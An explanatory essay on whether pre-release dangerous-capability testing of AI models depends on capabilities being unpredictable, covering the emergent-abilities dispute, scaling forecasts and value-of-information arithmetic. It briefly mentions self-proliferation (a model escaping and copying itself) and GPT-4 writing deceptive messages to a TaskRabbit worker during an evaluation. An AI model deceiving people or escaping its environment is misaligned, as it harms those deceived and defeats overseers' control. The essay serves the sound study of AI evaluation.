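# Does testing AI models for dangerous capabilities before release depend on those capabilities being unpredictable?

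## Background: capability tests, scaling trends and the dispute over emergent abilities

Companies that develop large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, test their major new models for dangerous capabilities before releasing them. These tests measure whether a particular model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as help build a weapon or break into computers. Developers do most of this pre-deployment testing themselves, on finished or nearly finished models, and bring in outside groups for part of it.

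Dangerous-capability tests measure a model's capability, which is what it can do when someone prompts, equips and trains it properly for the task. Capability differs from propensity, which is what the model tends to do in given circumstances.

In 2023, defenders of testing often argued that dangerous capabilities appear unpredictably as models grow, so nobody can know what a new model can do without testing it. Critics answered that the apparent jumps in capability came from how researchers scored the models.

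### One test, from threat to decision

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, with a system card, the document in which a developer describes how it tested a model and what it concluded. The biological part of the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) starts with the threat of a novice who wants to create a biological or chemical danger that experts already know how to make. OpenAI hypothesizes that such a person gets stuck mainly in the laboratory, where they need hands-on knowledge that is hard to learn from reading and have to work out why experiments fail. That hypothesis makes an otherwise innocent skill worth testing. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide by Musheno from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, calls a skill dangerous only when it materially weakens a constraint on a credible path to harm.

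The task is a set of 322 questions from SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit. PhD-level virologists wrote and reviewed the questions. Each one describes a laboratory problem, sometimes with an image, and gives four to ten statements about it. The model gets credit for a question only if it selects every true statement and no false ones.

Elicitation is the use of prompting, tools and extra training to bring out what a model can do. OpenAI tried several methods and warns that its results are a lower bound, since better prompting or further training might bring out more. OpenAI also trains its models to decline some questions that could serve both medicine and weapons, so a raw score reflects refusals as well as ability. The company therefore also reports a score that counts every refusal as a correct answer. Astra scored 55.78% before this adjustment and 63.11% after it. On a different test,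 of 60 multiple-choice questions about hands-on knowledge, the adjustment raised Astra's score from 63.33% to 90%, past the 80% threshold OpenAI had set.

A danger threshold is the level of a capability at which a developer or regulator requires safeguards or forbids release. OpenAI defines its "High" threshold in words, as meaningful help to a novice in creating a known severe threat, so it needs a number to represent the threshold in tests. For the virology questions, it based that number on the scores of 36 virology experts recruited by SecureBio. The experts averaged 22.1%, and OpenAI used the score of the expert at the 78th percentile, 30.8%, rounded to 31%. Astra scored well above 31%.

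Astra exceeded the indicative line on three of the four tests for the High level, though OpenAI suspects that two of those three have become too easy to be informative. On the fourth, which asks for written answers about faulty laboratory protocols, Astra scored 45.37% even after the adjustment, below the line of 54%. OpenAI treated the model as High as a precaution and released it with safeguards against misuse. For biology, these include refusal training, blocks on dangerous content and bans on offending accounts. Astra scored below the line on all four harder tests, which concern help to experts in creating novel threats, so OpenAI did not apply the next tier of protection. The same round of testing had a different result in cybersecurity, where OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as the company's first model to reach the top level, "Critical", and reports significantly stronger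 protections against harmful cyber actions.

Developers can set different cutoffs for the same questions. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 counts a virology score as notable once it matches the average expert's score of 0.221, while OpenAI uses the 80th percentile. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58, so the difference had no practical effect. Anthropic found it hard to say with full confidence whether the model had crossed the threshold that the test is meant to help assess, but applied the corresponding protections anyway.

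### Smooth loss, uneven abilities

To forecast a result like Astra's, one would fit a scaling trend to earlier models and extend it to later ones. A scaling trend relates measured performance to time or to inputs such as training compute. The best-known trends concern loss. A language model learns by predicting the next token, which is a word, a piece of a word or a few digits. The loss for each token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is zero if that probability was 1 and about 0.69 if it was 0.5.

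Loss falls smoothly as developers add compute, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic calculations of a training run. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) noted in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* that such curves spanned more than seven orders of magnitude. But they focused on tasks where scores stayed at the level of random guessing across a wide range of model sizes, then rose well above that level.

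Wei and colleagues defined an emergent ability as one that smaller models lack and larger models have, and concluded that nobody could have predicted it simply by extrapolating from the smaller models. One of their examples is adding and subtracting three-digit numbers and multiplying two-digit ones. OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero on this arithmetic over several orders of magnitude of compute, then jumped at about 2 × 10²² FLOP, in a model with 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). That point is the ability's onset, the scale or date at which a capability first reaches a stated level. Google's LaMDA models reached it only at about 10²³ FLOP and 68 billion parameters. Wei and colleagues said that the onset is not fixed, and that better training data, for instance, could make an ability appear at a smaller scale.

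Word in Context tests whether a model understands what a word means in its setting. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance on it when shown a single worked example. GPT-3's developers suspected that the model's architecture or training objective was the cause, and proposed training a different kind of model at the same size. More scale turned out to be enough. Google's PaLM, which has the same general design as GPT-3, beat chance at 540 billion parameters and about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training compute.

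Wei and colleagues also anticipated the later criticism, warning that a metric requiring an exactly correct answer could make a series of small gains look like a sudden new ability. On six of their tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answers improved even among small models whose task scores did not. They did not think this settled the matter, because the improving loss did not let them predict where the jump would come, and some jumps occurred on classification tasks, where a correct answer does not depend on a chain of steps.

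### The ten-digit answer

In April 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo turned that warning into a general explanation in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* They split emergence into two properties: sharpness, the seemingly instant change from absent to present, and unpredictability, because nobody seems able to foresee the scale at which the change comes. They argued that the metric could produce both properties even if the model itself improved smoothly.

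In their mathematical model, the loss per token falls as a power law in the number of parameters *N*, written (*N*/*c*)^α, where *c* is a constant and α is negative. The probability *p* of getting one token right is then exp(−(*N*/*c*)^α), which rises smoothly towards 1 as *N* grows. If an answer of *L* tokens counts as correct only when every token is correct, and errors are independent, the expected score is *p*^*L*.

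Take a sum whose answer has ten digits, and treat each digit as one token.

| Chance of getting each digit right | Average number of digits right | Chance of getting the whole answer right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.001 |
| 0.8 | 8 | 0.11 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 9.5 | 0.60 |

A large improvement, from five correct digits to eight, raises a model's all-or-nothing score only from roughly zero to 11%. A later improvement of just half a digit, from 9 to 9.5, adds 25 percentage points. A plot of the last column therefore stays flat for a long stretch and then rises sharply, while a plot of the middle column rises steadily, even though both columns score the same answers from the same models.

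Small test sets make the early part of the curve look even flatter. The model in the top row answers about one question in a thousand correctly, so on a test of 100 questions it will score zero about nine times out of ten. On 10,000 questions it would get about ten right, and the ability would no longer look absent. Large gaps in size between the tested models can make the later rise look steeper. The four GPT-3 models that Schaeffer and colleagues could query had 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters, so any improvement within the 26-fold gap between the last two appears on a chart as a single jump.

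Real digits are not independent, since a mistake in carrying can make neighboring digits wrong too. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge this and treat the formula as an approximation. To test it, they gave the GPT-3 family two arithmetic tasks and scored the same outputs with two metrics. For answers of four or five digits, exact accuracy showed the familiar jump as model size increased, while token edit distance, which counts how many tokens are wrong, improved smoothly. When they generated more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance on exact accuracy.

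Schaeffer and colleagues also examined the emergent abilities that others had reported on BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced suite of more than 200 benchmarks. Over 92% of these appeared under two metrics. One is exact string match, and the other gives a multiple-choice answer full credit if the model assigned the correct option the highest probability, and no credit otherwise. By itself, the figure would mean little if most tasks used those metrics anyway. The rescoring experiments are stronger evidence because they hold the model's answers fixed. In a second such experiment, LaMDA's jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared under the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the correct answers. The paper won an outstanding-paper award at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

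### Sudden is not the same as unpredictable

For testing, whether the jumps can be forecast matters more than whether they are "real". In the ten-digit example, the score in the last column rises steeply, but anyone who knows the scoring rule and the trend in per-digit accuracy can forecast the rise. Suppose a regulator sets the danger threshold at getting the whole answer right half the time. Models reach that threshold when *p*¹⁰ = 0.5, which means a per-digit accuracy of about 0.933. A forecaster can work this out while every existing model still scores close to zero.

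The same holds for the steepest possible jump. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, considers a hidden score that grows gradually with scale *s*, as *a* log *s* + *b*, and a benchmark result that is 0 until the score passes a level τ and 1 afterwards. The jump occurs at *s* = exp((τ − *b*)/*a*), so anyone who knows *a*, *b* and τ can calculate where it will be.

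A steep rise in scores magnifies forecasting errors. When per-digit accuracy is near 0.95, mispredicting it by one percentage point shifts the predicted score for whole answers by about six points. But forecasts of gradual trends can also be wrong. A capability may improve slowly for years and still arrive earlier than predicted because a new training method changed the trend.

In their definition of emergent abilities, Wei and colleagues move from "absent in smaller models" to "not predictable from smaller models". That inference holds only if the prediction is made by extrapolating the smaller models' flat scores. Other measurements of the same models may contain the information needed to predict the ability.

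Later research has found that some sharp transitions remain under smoother metrics. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked models' performance on two exam-style benchmarks, MMLU and C-Eval, during training. Accuracy, the probability given to the correct choice and the Brier score all began to improve only after the training loss had dropped below a certain value, so the smoother metrics Schaeffer proposed did not remove the threshold. Forecasters can use such a threshold because loss follows a trend, but they must first locate it, and in these experiments that required models that had already passed it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported cases of emergence but not others, much as the survey *Emergent Abilities in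 Large Language Models* (2025) had found.

When the Mirage paper appeared, Stanford's institute for artificial intelligence, HAI, reported Schaeffer's view that people could perhaps stop worrying about one particular concern, unpredictable models with emergent capabilities. A reader could easily conclude that testing has also lost much of its justification. If developers and governments could predict the exact onset of every dangerous capability from scaling trends, would they still have good reason to test a finished model before its release?

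## The argument from unpredictability to testing, premise by premise

Two papers from 2023 argued for testing in a way that the dispute over emergence later put in doubt. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, May 2023) started from the observation that general-purpose AI systems tended to show "new and hard-to-forecast capabilities", including harmful ones that their developers had not intended. It then argued that developers and regulators who want to limit the risks must be able to identify these capabilities.

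In July 2023, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues called this difficulty the "Unexpected Capabilities Problem" in *Frontier AI Regulation*. They wrote that capabilities can improve unpredictably and that people often cannot fully understand them without intensive testing. They inferred that unless regulation requires enough testing before release, it may fail to keep released models from posing severe risks.

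Neither group numbered its premises, but the argument needs at least four:

1. A new model can have a dangerous capability that nobody predicted it would have.
2. Developers and regulators can find that capability before release only by testing the model.
3. If they release the model without finding it, they will leave out safeguards that would have prevented severe harm.
4. Testing prevents enough harm, on average, to justify its cost.

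The conclusion is that developers should test new models for dangerous capabilities before release and regulators should require them to. The dispute over emergent abilities is relevant only to premise 1, though the other three premises also have weaknesses.

### What each premise needs

The evidence for premise 1 was indirect in 2023. Anderljung and colleagues pointed to models that had suddenly become better at modular arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Farsi. None of these skills is dangerous, and they wrote that models at the time did not yet appear to have capabilities that posed severe risks to public safety. They inferred that a dangerous skill could appear as unexpectedly as a harmless one. This inference is reasonable because developers train a model on broad text and do not choose its skills one by one.

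"Nobody predicted" has to mean that nobody could say which model would be the first to have each dangerous capability. People in 2023 had a good idea of what kinds of capability to expect. Shevlane and colleagues listed nine, including cyber-offense, weapons acquisition and self-proliferation, which is a model's ability to escape its environment and keep copies of itself running elsewhere. The argument works only on this reading, because a dangerous-capability test measures something specific. Someone had to think of laboratory troubleshooting as a danger before SecureBio's virologists could write questions about it. If nobody has imagined a kind of capability, nobody has written a test for it, and premise 2 fails. Shevlane and colleagues accept this and count unknown threats among the limitations of testing.

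The word "only" in premise 2 is too strong, because researchers can also study the incentives that act on a model during training or examine its internal workings. Developers can learn from a limited release too. Anderljung and colleagues call this a key way of learning the outer limits of what models can do, and they quote Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, saying that some abilities come to light only after a million people have used a model. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, an explainer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), also warns that an evaluation can generally show that a model has a capability but cannot show that it lacks one. The argument can still work with a weaker premise, that testing is the best available way to find a dangerous capability before release.

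Premise 3 does not rely on unpredictability. Anderljung and colleagues cite two separate problems in support of it: users find ways around safeguards, and copies of models spread. In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model (the numbers that make up the trained network) to researchers who applied for access. Within a week, users had posted them on several websites. A developer cannot add safeguards to copies that other people already hold.

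But premise 3 also assumes that a worrying result would change what the developer does. Anderljung and colleagues proposed rules to ensure this. Under these rules, the developer can release the model without extra restrictions if an assessment finds no severe risk. In an intermediate case, such as their example of an assistant that helps design vaccines but could also predict which pathogens would escape them, the developer adds safeguards. If safeguards cannot reduce a severe risk with enough confidence, the developer does not release the model. The premise does not support testing by a developer that would release the same model with the same safeguards whatever the result.

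On premise 4, testing has dangers as well as costs. Shevlane and colleagues warn that someone could train a model on the test questions to make it more dangerous, or use the testers' elicitation methods on a similar model. Competitors who see the results might rush their own releases. Testing can also affect people outside the laboratory. When the Alignment Research Center evaluated GPT-4, it used the model to write deceptive messages to a worker on TaskRabbit, a site where people hire others for small jobs. Anderljung and colleagues add that the cost of complying with regulation slows innovation. Neither group estimated how much harm testing would prevent, so premise 4 was a judgment.

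### Four meanings of "unpredictable"

The word "unpredictable" in these arguments covers four different situations.

An **unforeseen onset** is one whose scale or date nobody predicted. A **sudden onset** is a steep rise in performance over a small increase in scale. As the ten-digit sums showed, forecasters can sometimes predict a sudden onset, and they can fail to predict a gradual one.

A **hidden capability** is one that a finished model already has but nobody has found. GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason step by step could greatly improve its performance, without making the model any larger. Testers can also miss a capability because the right test takes time to build. The RAND Corporation ran an experiment in which groups with and without a language model spent hundreds of hours devising plans for biological attacks. The model did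 not seem to help. But according to the CSET explainer, it took almost a year after GPT-4's release to develop and carry out trials of this kind, and the public could use the model throughout.

An **added capability** is one that a model gains after release, when someone trains it further or gives it new tools. Companies often let customers fine-tune a model, which means training it further on data for a particular task. Others connect models to search engines, calculators or larger programs. Anderljung and colleagues compare a model with tools to a carpenter, whose abilities depend partly on the tools available.

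Whether a capability was hidden at release or added later depends on what counts as the model's own ability. In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues listed step-by-step prompting among the techniques that unlock new capabilities after release, while Shevlane and colleagues treated it as revealing something the model could already do. Shevlane and colleagues are right about step-by-step prompting, because a model's capability includes whatever proper prompting can bring out. A capability is then added only when it depends on a tool or method that did not exist at release. Testers can uncover hidden capabilities before release through better elicitation, but they cannot try a tool that nobody has invented. Anderljung and colleagues therefore wanted developers to repeat a lighter risk assessment after release, for instance every three months.

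### How far the criticism of metrics reaches

A change of metric can make a jump disappear, which is a serious challenge to many reports of sudden onset. Schaeffer and colleagues also suspected that some of the reported jumps were due to chance. BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and 10 model families, so there are tens of thousands of combinations in which a jump might appear. But they wrote that their paper should not be read as claiming that language models cannot have emergent abilities.

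The result is weaker evidence against unforeseen onset. A smooth metric helps forecasters only if they have it beforehand, and Schaeffer and colleagues found theirs after other researchers had reported the jumps. Jason Wei, who led the 2022 paper on emergence, replied in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* (2023) that a smooth metric would be very significant if it let researchers predict the score they care about, but that he had seen no substantial evidence that it could. He wrote that researchers could predict GPT-4's loss on some evaluations from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute, but that other behaviors were unpredictable even from models trained with half the compute.

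Schaeffer's own later research supports some of Wei's caution. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) studied five families of models on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. For each question, they measured how closely a model's score followed its training compute. On ARC Challenge, one of the benchmarks, the log probability that a model gave to the correct answer had a correlation with compute above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. That share fell to about 40% when they compared the correct answer's probability with those of the wrong options, as a multiple-choice score requires, and it fell further when they scored simple accuracy.

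For example, suppose a model gives the correct option a probability of 0.30 and the most tempting wrong option 0.35, so it answers incorrectly. A larger model raises the correct option to 0.40. It answers correctly if that wrong option has fallen to 0.20, but not if it has risen to 0.45. A forecaster who predicted the 0.40 exactly would still not know whether the larger model got the question right. The Brier score, which had smoothed out LaMDA's jumps in the earlier paper, did not solve this problem because it also depends on the wrong options. Schaeffer and colleagues suggested that researchers might find scaling trends for the wrong options too, which would make such scores easier to predict.

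The 2023 result does not cover hidden or added capabilities. Schaeffer and colleagues rescored answers that the models had already given, whereas a better prompt or a new tool would produce different answers. When they used a larger set of arithmetic questions, they found a hidden capability in the smaller GPT-3 models. They also advised anyone who prefers all-or-nothing metrics to test more thoroughly, with a lot of data.

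A perfect forecast of when each capability will appear would do much more than a change of metric. If it predicted what each model could do with the best prompting and tools of its time, it would also reveal hidden capabilities. Capabilities added later would still be a problem unless the forecast also covered tools and training methods not yet invented.

### Three ways to depend on a premise

The claim that testing "depends on" unpredictability can mean three different things, and they need different evidence.

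On the strictest reading, the argument says that developers should test only if dangerous capabilities are unpredictable. One coherent counterexample is enough to refute this. Suppose a developer can predict its models' capabilities exactly. A regulator with no access to the training records and no reason to take the developer's word would still have a reason to test. Shevlane and colleagues note that safety rules for food, drugs, airliners and cars all rely on tools for assessing the risks of new products, and few people would justify crash tests by claiming that cars gain new properties unpredictably as they get bigger.

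A weaker claim is that every good argument for testing uses the premise that capabilities are unpredictable. Testing might then be worthwhile even if capabilities were predictable, but nobody could give a good reason to think so. One good argument for testing that doesn't use the premise would refute this claim. Shevlane and colleagues offer several candidates. They want tests of a model's propensity to use its capabilities harmfully, results that developers can report to outsiders, and results that guide how strongly developers protect a model against theft.

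Unpredictability is an unstated premise of some of these arguments. In the argument from theft, a security team needs to know how dangerous a model is, but the team could learn this from an exact forecast it trusted as well as from a test. The argument therefore holds only if the forecast is missing, wrong or open to doubt. The argument from propensity depends less on unpredictability, because a trend in what models can do does not establish what a particular model tends to do.

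The most modest claim is that unpredictability only strengthens the case for testing. When nobody can predict when a capability will appear, a test of the finished model is more likely to reveal something new, so developers have more reason to run it. The better the forecasts, the weaker the case for testing would be, though it might not disappear. But unpredictability also makes tests on smaller models a poorer guide to the finished one. Shevlane and colleagues list emergence among the limitations of testing. They want developers to test small models and extrapolate the results before training a large one, and capabilities that appear only at greater scale make this much harder.

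Even if dangerous capabilities are predictable, it doesn't follow that developers need not test for them. The premise is that developers should test for these capabilities if they are unpredictable. That gives one sufficient reason to test, but there may be others. Concluding that predictable capabilities need no testing is a mistake called denying the antecedent. For example, engineers who have lost their calculations for a bridge should load it with weights before opening it to traffic, but engineers who still have their calculations may also want to do a load test to check that the builders followed the design.

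A critic can make the objection valid by changing "if" to "only if". The premise then becomes the strict claim of entailment, that developers should test only if capabilities are unpredictable, and the metric experiments provide no evidence for it.

None of this shows that developers *should* test. If capabilities are predictable, the 2023 argument loses its first premise and no longer supports its conclusion, even if the objection contains a mistake. Because testing has costs and dangers, its defenders need another reason for it, one that holds even if capabilities can be predicted.

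### What people concluded in 2023 and 2024

The broadest conclusion from the 2023 result appears in Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), an interview in which Schaeffer discussed artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities. Schaeffer accepted that AGI might have huge consequences, "but if it emerges, we should be able to see it coming." The remark is about whether AGI would arrive unforeseen, and Schaeffer did not make the faulty inference that developers could therefore stop testing. Still, it goes well beyond the experiments, which showed smooth improvement on particular tasks that researchers already knew how to score. To see AGI coming, someone would need to know which measurements to watch.

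Others also overstated the result. According to the CSET explainer, the science committee of the US House of Representatives wrote that "rigorous statistical analysis" had "debunked" the 2022 paper on emergence. Schaeffer and colleagues had claimed only that some reported abilities appeared to be mirages. In December 2023, the committee's Republican and Democratic leaders wrote to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which was setting up a new AI Safety Institute. The Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee's *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research* (2023) presents their letter as a call for care in funding safety research, which is a separate issue from whether developers should test their models. In February 2024, Quanta Magazine described the ability to add as "gradual and predictable" on the new metrics, but reported that other scientists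 did not think the work had fully dispelled the idea of emergence.

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and the founder of the education company DeepLearning.AI, reached a more reassuring conclusion. In the letter *Why Science-Fiction Scenarios of AI’s Emergent Behavior Are Likely to Remain Fictional*, Ng (2024) argued that a model's ability to deceive people would grow gradually, as a child's does, giving people plenty of time to notice and respond. Ng expected this as long as developers kept monitoring their systems' capabilities and kept red-teaming them, which means deliberately trying to draw out harmful behavior. The letter therefore doesn't support ending testing, because its argument assumes that testing continues.

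Ng also infers too quickly that gradual progress will give early warning. His own example, AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, surprised the public even though computers had been improving at the game for years. A capability that grows steadily with scale could also go from harmless to dangerous between one model and the next if the gap in scale is large, as it was between the two largest GPT-3 models. Anderljung and colleagues suggested that safety standards might rule out such large jumps between the models that developers train and release.

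In a post about the paper on the forum LessWrong on May 2, 2023, Matthew Barnett reasoned that if abilities are predictable, people can forecast dangerous ones before they arrive, which strengthens the case for building many benchmarks to track how capabilities improve with scale. Such forecasts require data from tests of existing models. Anderljung and colleagues similarly hoped that test results might reveal scaling trends for dangerous capabilities and let developers avoid them before training begins.

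Barnett's argument gives forecasters a good reason to test today's models, because each result can improve the next prediction. But that reason weakens as forecasts improve. If a forecast were exact and complete, another result would add nothing to it, and a developer would need some other reason to test a finished model.

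## What a test is worth when the forecast is perfect

The best argument that testing depends on uncertainty is that a test helps a developer only if the result might change the developer's decision, and a result the developer already knows cannot change it. Decision theorists have proved a general version of this claim.

### The value of information

*Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) recounts an example that Hosiasson, a Polish philosopher, published in 1931. A photographer must decide whether to travel to a country town on Sunday to take pictures, which is possible only in fine weather. Checking a weather report first would be useful if the photographer would cancel the trip on a prediction of rain. It would be useless if the photographer already knew that it would rain, or had to make the trip anyway.

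The value of information is how much the expected result of a decision improves when one can learn something before deciding. Suppose a developer must choose an act *a*, and a test has possible results *e*₁, *e*₂ and so on. Without the test, the developer chooses the act with the highest expected utility. With the test, it waits for the result, revises its probabilities and then chooses the best act in light of that result. If the test is free, its value is

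*V* = Σₖ P(*e*ₖ) · maxₐ E[*U*(*a*) | *e*ₖ] − maxₐ E[*U*(*a*)],

where *U*(*a*) is the utility of an act and E is the expected value. The first term averages the best the developer can do after each result, and the second is the best it can do without the test.

In 1967, the statistician I. J. Good proved that *V* is never negative. A developer can always ignore the result and do what it would have done anyway, so a free test cannot lower its expected utility. Skyrms explains in *The Value of Knowledge* that the gain is zero only when every result leads to the same act or the decision-maker is already certain of the result.

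If a forecast is perfect, the result of an error-free test is certain in advance, so the test is useless. A fallible test could give a surprising result, but it would be useless too. A developer that is certain its model is harmless will blame a worrying result on a fault in the test and release the model as planned.

A test can also be worth nothing when the developer knows very little. In *Reliability of AI Agents*, Zhang and Esposito (2026) study firms that evaluate AI agents already in use. They prove that a finding is worth nothing exactly when the best repair is the same under every finding. This happens if the firm cannot repair anything, or if repairs are free and unlimited, so that the firm would fix everything anyway. Similarly, a developer with free safeguards would put them on every model without needing a test.

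Good's theorem assumes that the test does not spoil the thing it measures or create new dangers. Skyrms illustrates spoiling with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and uses it up by lighting it to check. The theorem also assumes that the decider draws the right conclusion from the result and acts on it. Developers facing a deadline may instead dismiss early warnings as false positives, which *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) lists among the barriers to effective testing.

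### A worked example

Suppose a developer has finished a model and can release it with safeguards, which cost 4, or without them. If the model is above the danger threshold, releasing it without safeguards causes harm of 100. Safeguards prevent all of this harm, and a model below the threshold does no harm either way. Let *p* be the chance that the model is above the threshold.

Without a test, the average loss is 100*p* from an unguarded release and 4 from a guarded one, so the developer should add safeguards if *p* exceeds 0.04. With an error-free test, the developer adds them only if the model is dangerous, and the average loss is 4*p*. The test is worth the difference, min(100*p*, 4) − 4*p*.

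| Chance that the model is dangerous (*p*) | Expected loss without a test | Expected loss with an error-free test | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.005 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.48 |
| 0.03 | 3.00 | 0.12 | 2.88 |
| 0.04 | 4.00 | 0.16 | 3.84 |
| 0.5 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 0 |

The test's value peaks at *p* = 0.04, where the developer has no reason to prefer releasing with or without safeguards. At lower values of *p*, the test is useful because it can keep the developer from releasing a dangerous model without safeguards, while at higher values it can show that safeguards are unnecessary and avoid their cost. If the test costs 0.5, it is worth running when *p* is between about 0.0052 (about 1 in 190) and 0.875.

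Real tests are sometimes wrong. Suppose the test misses one dangerous model in five but never flags a safe one. At *p* = 0.03, the expected loss with the test is then 0.03 × (0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 100), or about 0.70, and the value of the test falls from 2.88 to about 2.30. Once *p* exceeds about 0.17, the chance of danger stays above 0.04 even after a clean result, so the developer would add safeguards whatever the result. The test is then worth nothing, although an error-free one would still be valuable.

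Clean results are especially weak evidence about rare harms. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026), a paper from a security company's research lab, compares a model that gives a harmful answer to one prompt in 1,000 with a safer model that does so for one in 2,000. The worse model would get through 520 prompts without a harmful answer about 59% of the time, and the safer one about 77% of the time. In the worked example, such a result would lead the developer to drop its safeguards only if *p* had started between 0.04 and about 0.051. If a procedure instead draws harmful output from 90% of dangerous models and only 10% of acceptable ones, one failed attempt to draw harmful output is as informative as about 4,400 clean prompts. A developer that is uncertain whether its model is dangerous therefore has a reason to want a good test, but a poor test may still be a waste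 of money.

Doctors use the same reasoning to decide when to order a test. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) describes Pauker and Kassirer's method, in which a test is useful only when the chance of disease lies between two limits. Below the lower limit, even a positive result would not justify treatment, and above the upper limit, even a negative result would not justify withholding it.

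Boyles and colleagues estimated these limits for a rapid tuberculosis test from clinicians' decisions about hypothetical patients with HIV. The limits were 0.08% and 23% for hospital patients in unstable condition, and 8.2% and 97% for stable patients. The test was the same, but a missed diagnosis is more dangerous for an unstable patient. De Rooij and colleagues report that most doctors said they would not treat below a probability of 20% to 50%, while the cutoff calculated from expected harms was 2% to 3%. A developer and a regulator might likewise agree on *p* and still disagree about whether a test is worth running.

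They might also count different losses. Suppose the developer would bear only 5 of the 100 units of harm and other people would bear the rest. At *p* = 0.03, an error-free test is worth 0.03 to the developer, less than its cost of 0.5. If everyone's losses count, the test is worth 2.88. The theorem's value of zero likewise applies to a particular decider with particular stakes.

### How accurate the forecast has to be

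A scaling trend usually gives a predicted score, which we can convert to *p* if we know how large the forecast errors tend to be. Suppose the trend predicts that a new model will score 90 and the danger threshold is 100. The model is dangerous if its actual score exceeds the prediction by more than 10 points. If the errors are normally distributed around zero with standard deviation σ, the probability of this is *p* = 1 − Φ(10/σ), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

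| Standard deviation of the forecast error (σ) | Chance that the model is dangerous (*p*) | Value of an error-free test |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0000003 | 0.00003 |
| 3 | 0.0004 | 0.04 |
| 3.9 | 0.0052 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.023 | 2.18 |
| 5.7 | 0.040 | 3.81 |
| 10 | 0.159 | 3.37 |

The test is worth running once the forecast error σ exceeds about 3.9. Below that, the developer can skip the test even though its forecast is imperfect. The case against testing is therefore stronger than it would be if it required a perfect forecast.

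How precise the forecast must be depends on the gap between the predicted score and the threshold. If the predicted score were 95, the developer would need a σ below about 1.95 to skip the test. The gap shrinks as models approach the threshold, so a forecast precise enough for one model may be too rough for the next. Forecasts above the threshold can be less precise, because a mistake there leads to unnecessary safeguards rather than the release of a dangerous model without them. If the predicted score were 110, the test would be worth running only if σ exceeded about 8.7.

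These figures depend heavily on the shape of the distribution of forecast errors, because near the break-even point *p* is the chance of an unusually large error. Suppose that one forecast in 50 fails badly because of something the trend does not capture, such as a new training method, and that in half of those cases the model is above the threshold. Then *p* is about 0.01 however small the ordinary errors are, and the test is worth 0.96, almost twice its cost.

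Regulators sometimes use a simpler rule. *A value of information framework for assessing the trade-offs associated with uncertainty* (Hagiwara, Paoli and colleagues, 2022) models a chemical regulator who compares estimated risk with a fixed target and asks for more data only if the target lies between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the estimate. In the worked example with σ = 5, the 95th percentile of the forecast is 98.2, just below the threshold, so a regulator using this rule would approve the model without testing it. But the test is worth 2.18, more than four times its cost. The rule goes wrong because it treats a chance below 5% as negligible even when the potential harm is 25 times the cost of safeguards. The framework's other decision-maker weighs the costs of harm and control directly, as the worked example does.

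Delay can also make a test not worth running. Hagiwara and colleagues compared toxicity tests in hypothetical cases and found that how long a test took greatly affected its value, because people remained exposed to the chemical while the regulator waited. They also cite an earlier analysis that found lifetime tests on rodents not cost-effective for most chemicals. Waiting to release an AI model loses the developer sales and delays any benefits to users, although the public is not exposed to an unreleased model in the same way. In the worked example, no test can be worth more than 3.84, so a delay that costs more than that is never worthwhile for the developer.

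### The four conditions

A perfect forecast makes a test of the finished model worthless if four conditions all hold:

1. The forecast is exact.
2. It covers everything the decision turns on.
3. The decider has the forecast and believes it.
4. Informing that decision is the test's only use.

The worked example is built to meet the last three conditions. The only unknown is whether the model is above the threshold, the developer relies on its own estimate of *p*, and the test's only purpose is to help the developer choose between a guarded and an unguarded release. Setting *p* to 0 or 1 also meets the first condition, and the test then has no value.

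The conditions can fail separately. A developer with an exact forecast of a model's virology score would still not know how often its filters would block a dangerous request. A regulator that distrusts the developer's forecast has its own *p*, so a test that is worthless to the developer could still be valuable to the regulator. Someone with no role in the release decision, such as a scientist studying how models acquire skills, might also have a use for the result.

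A forecast can be exact without anyone having good reason to rely on it. A good record might lead a developer to trust a forecasting method, but it is weaker evidence than it seems. Kaur calculates that a tester needs 299 trials without a failure to rule out a failure rate of 1%, if it accepts a 5% chance of being wrong. In the worked example, the developer can skip the test only if fewer than about 0.52% of models with a "safe" forecast are dangerous. By the same formula, it would need about 574 correct forecasts in a row to rule out a rate that high, and no developer has trained close to that many frontier models.

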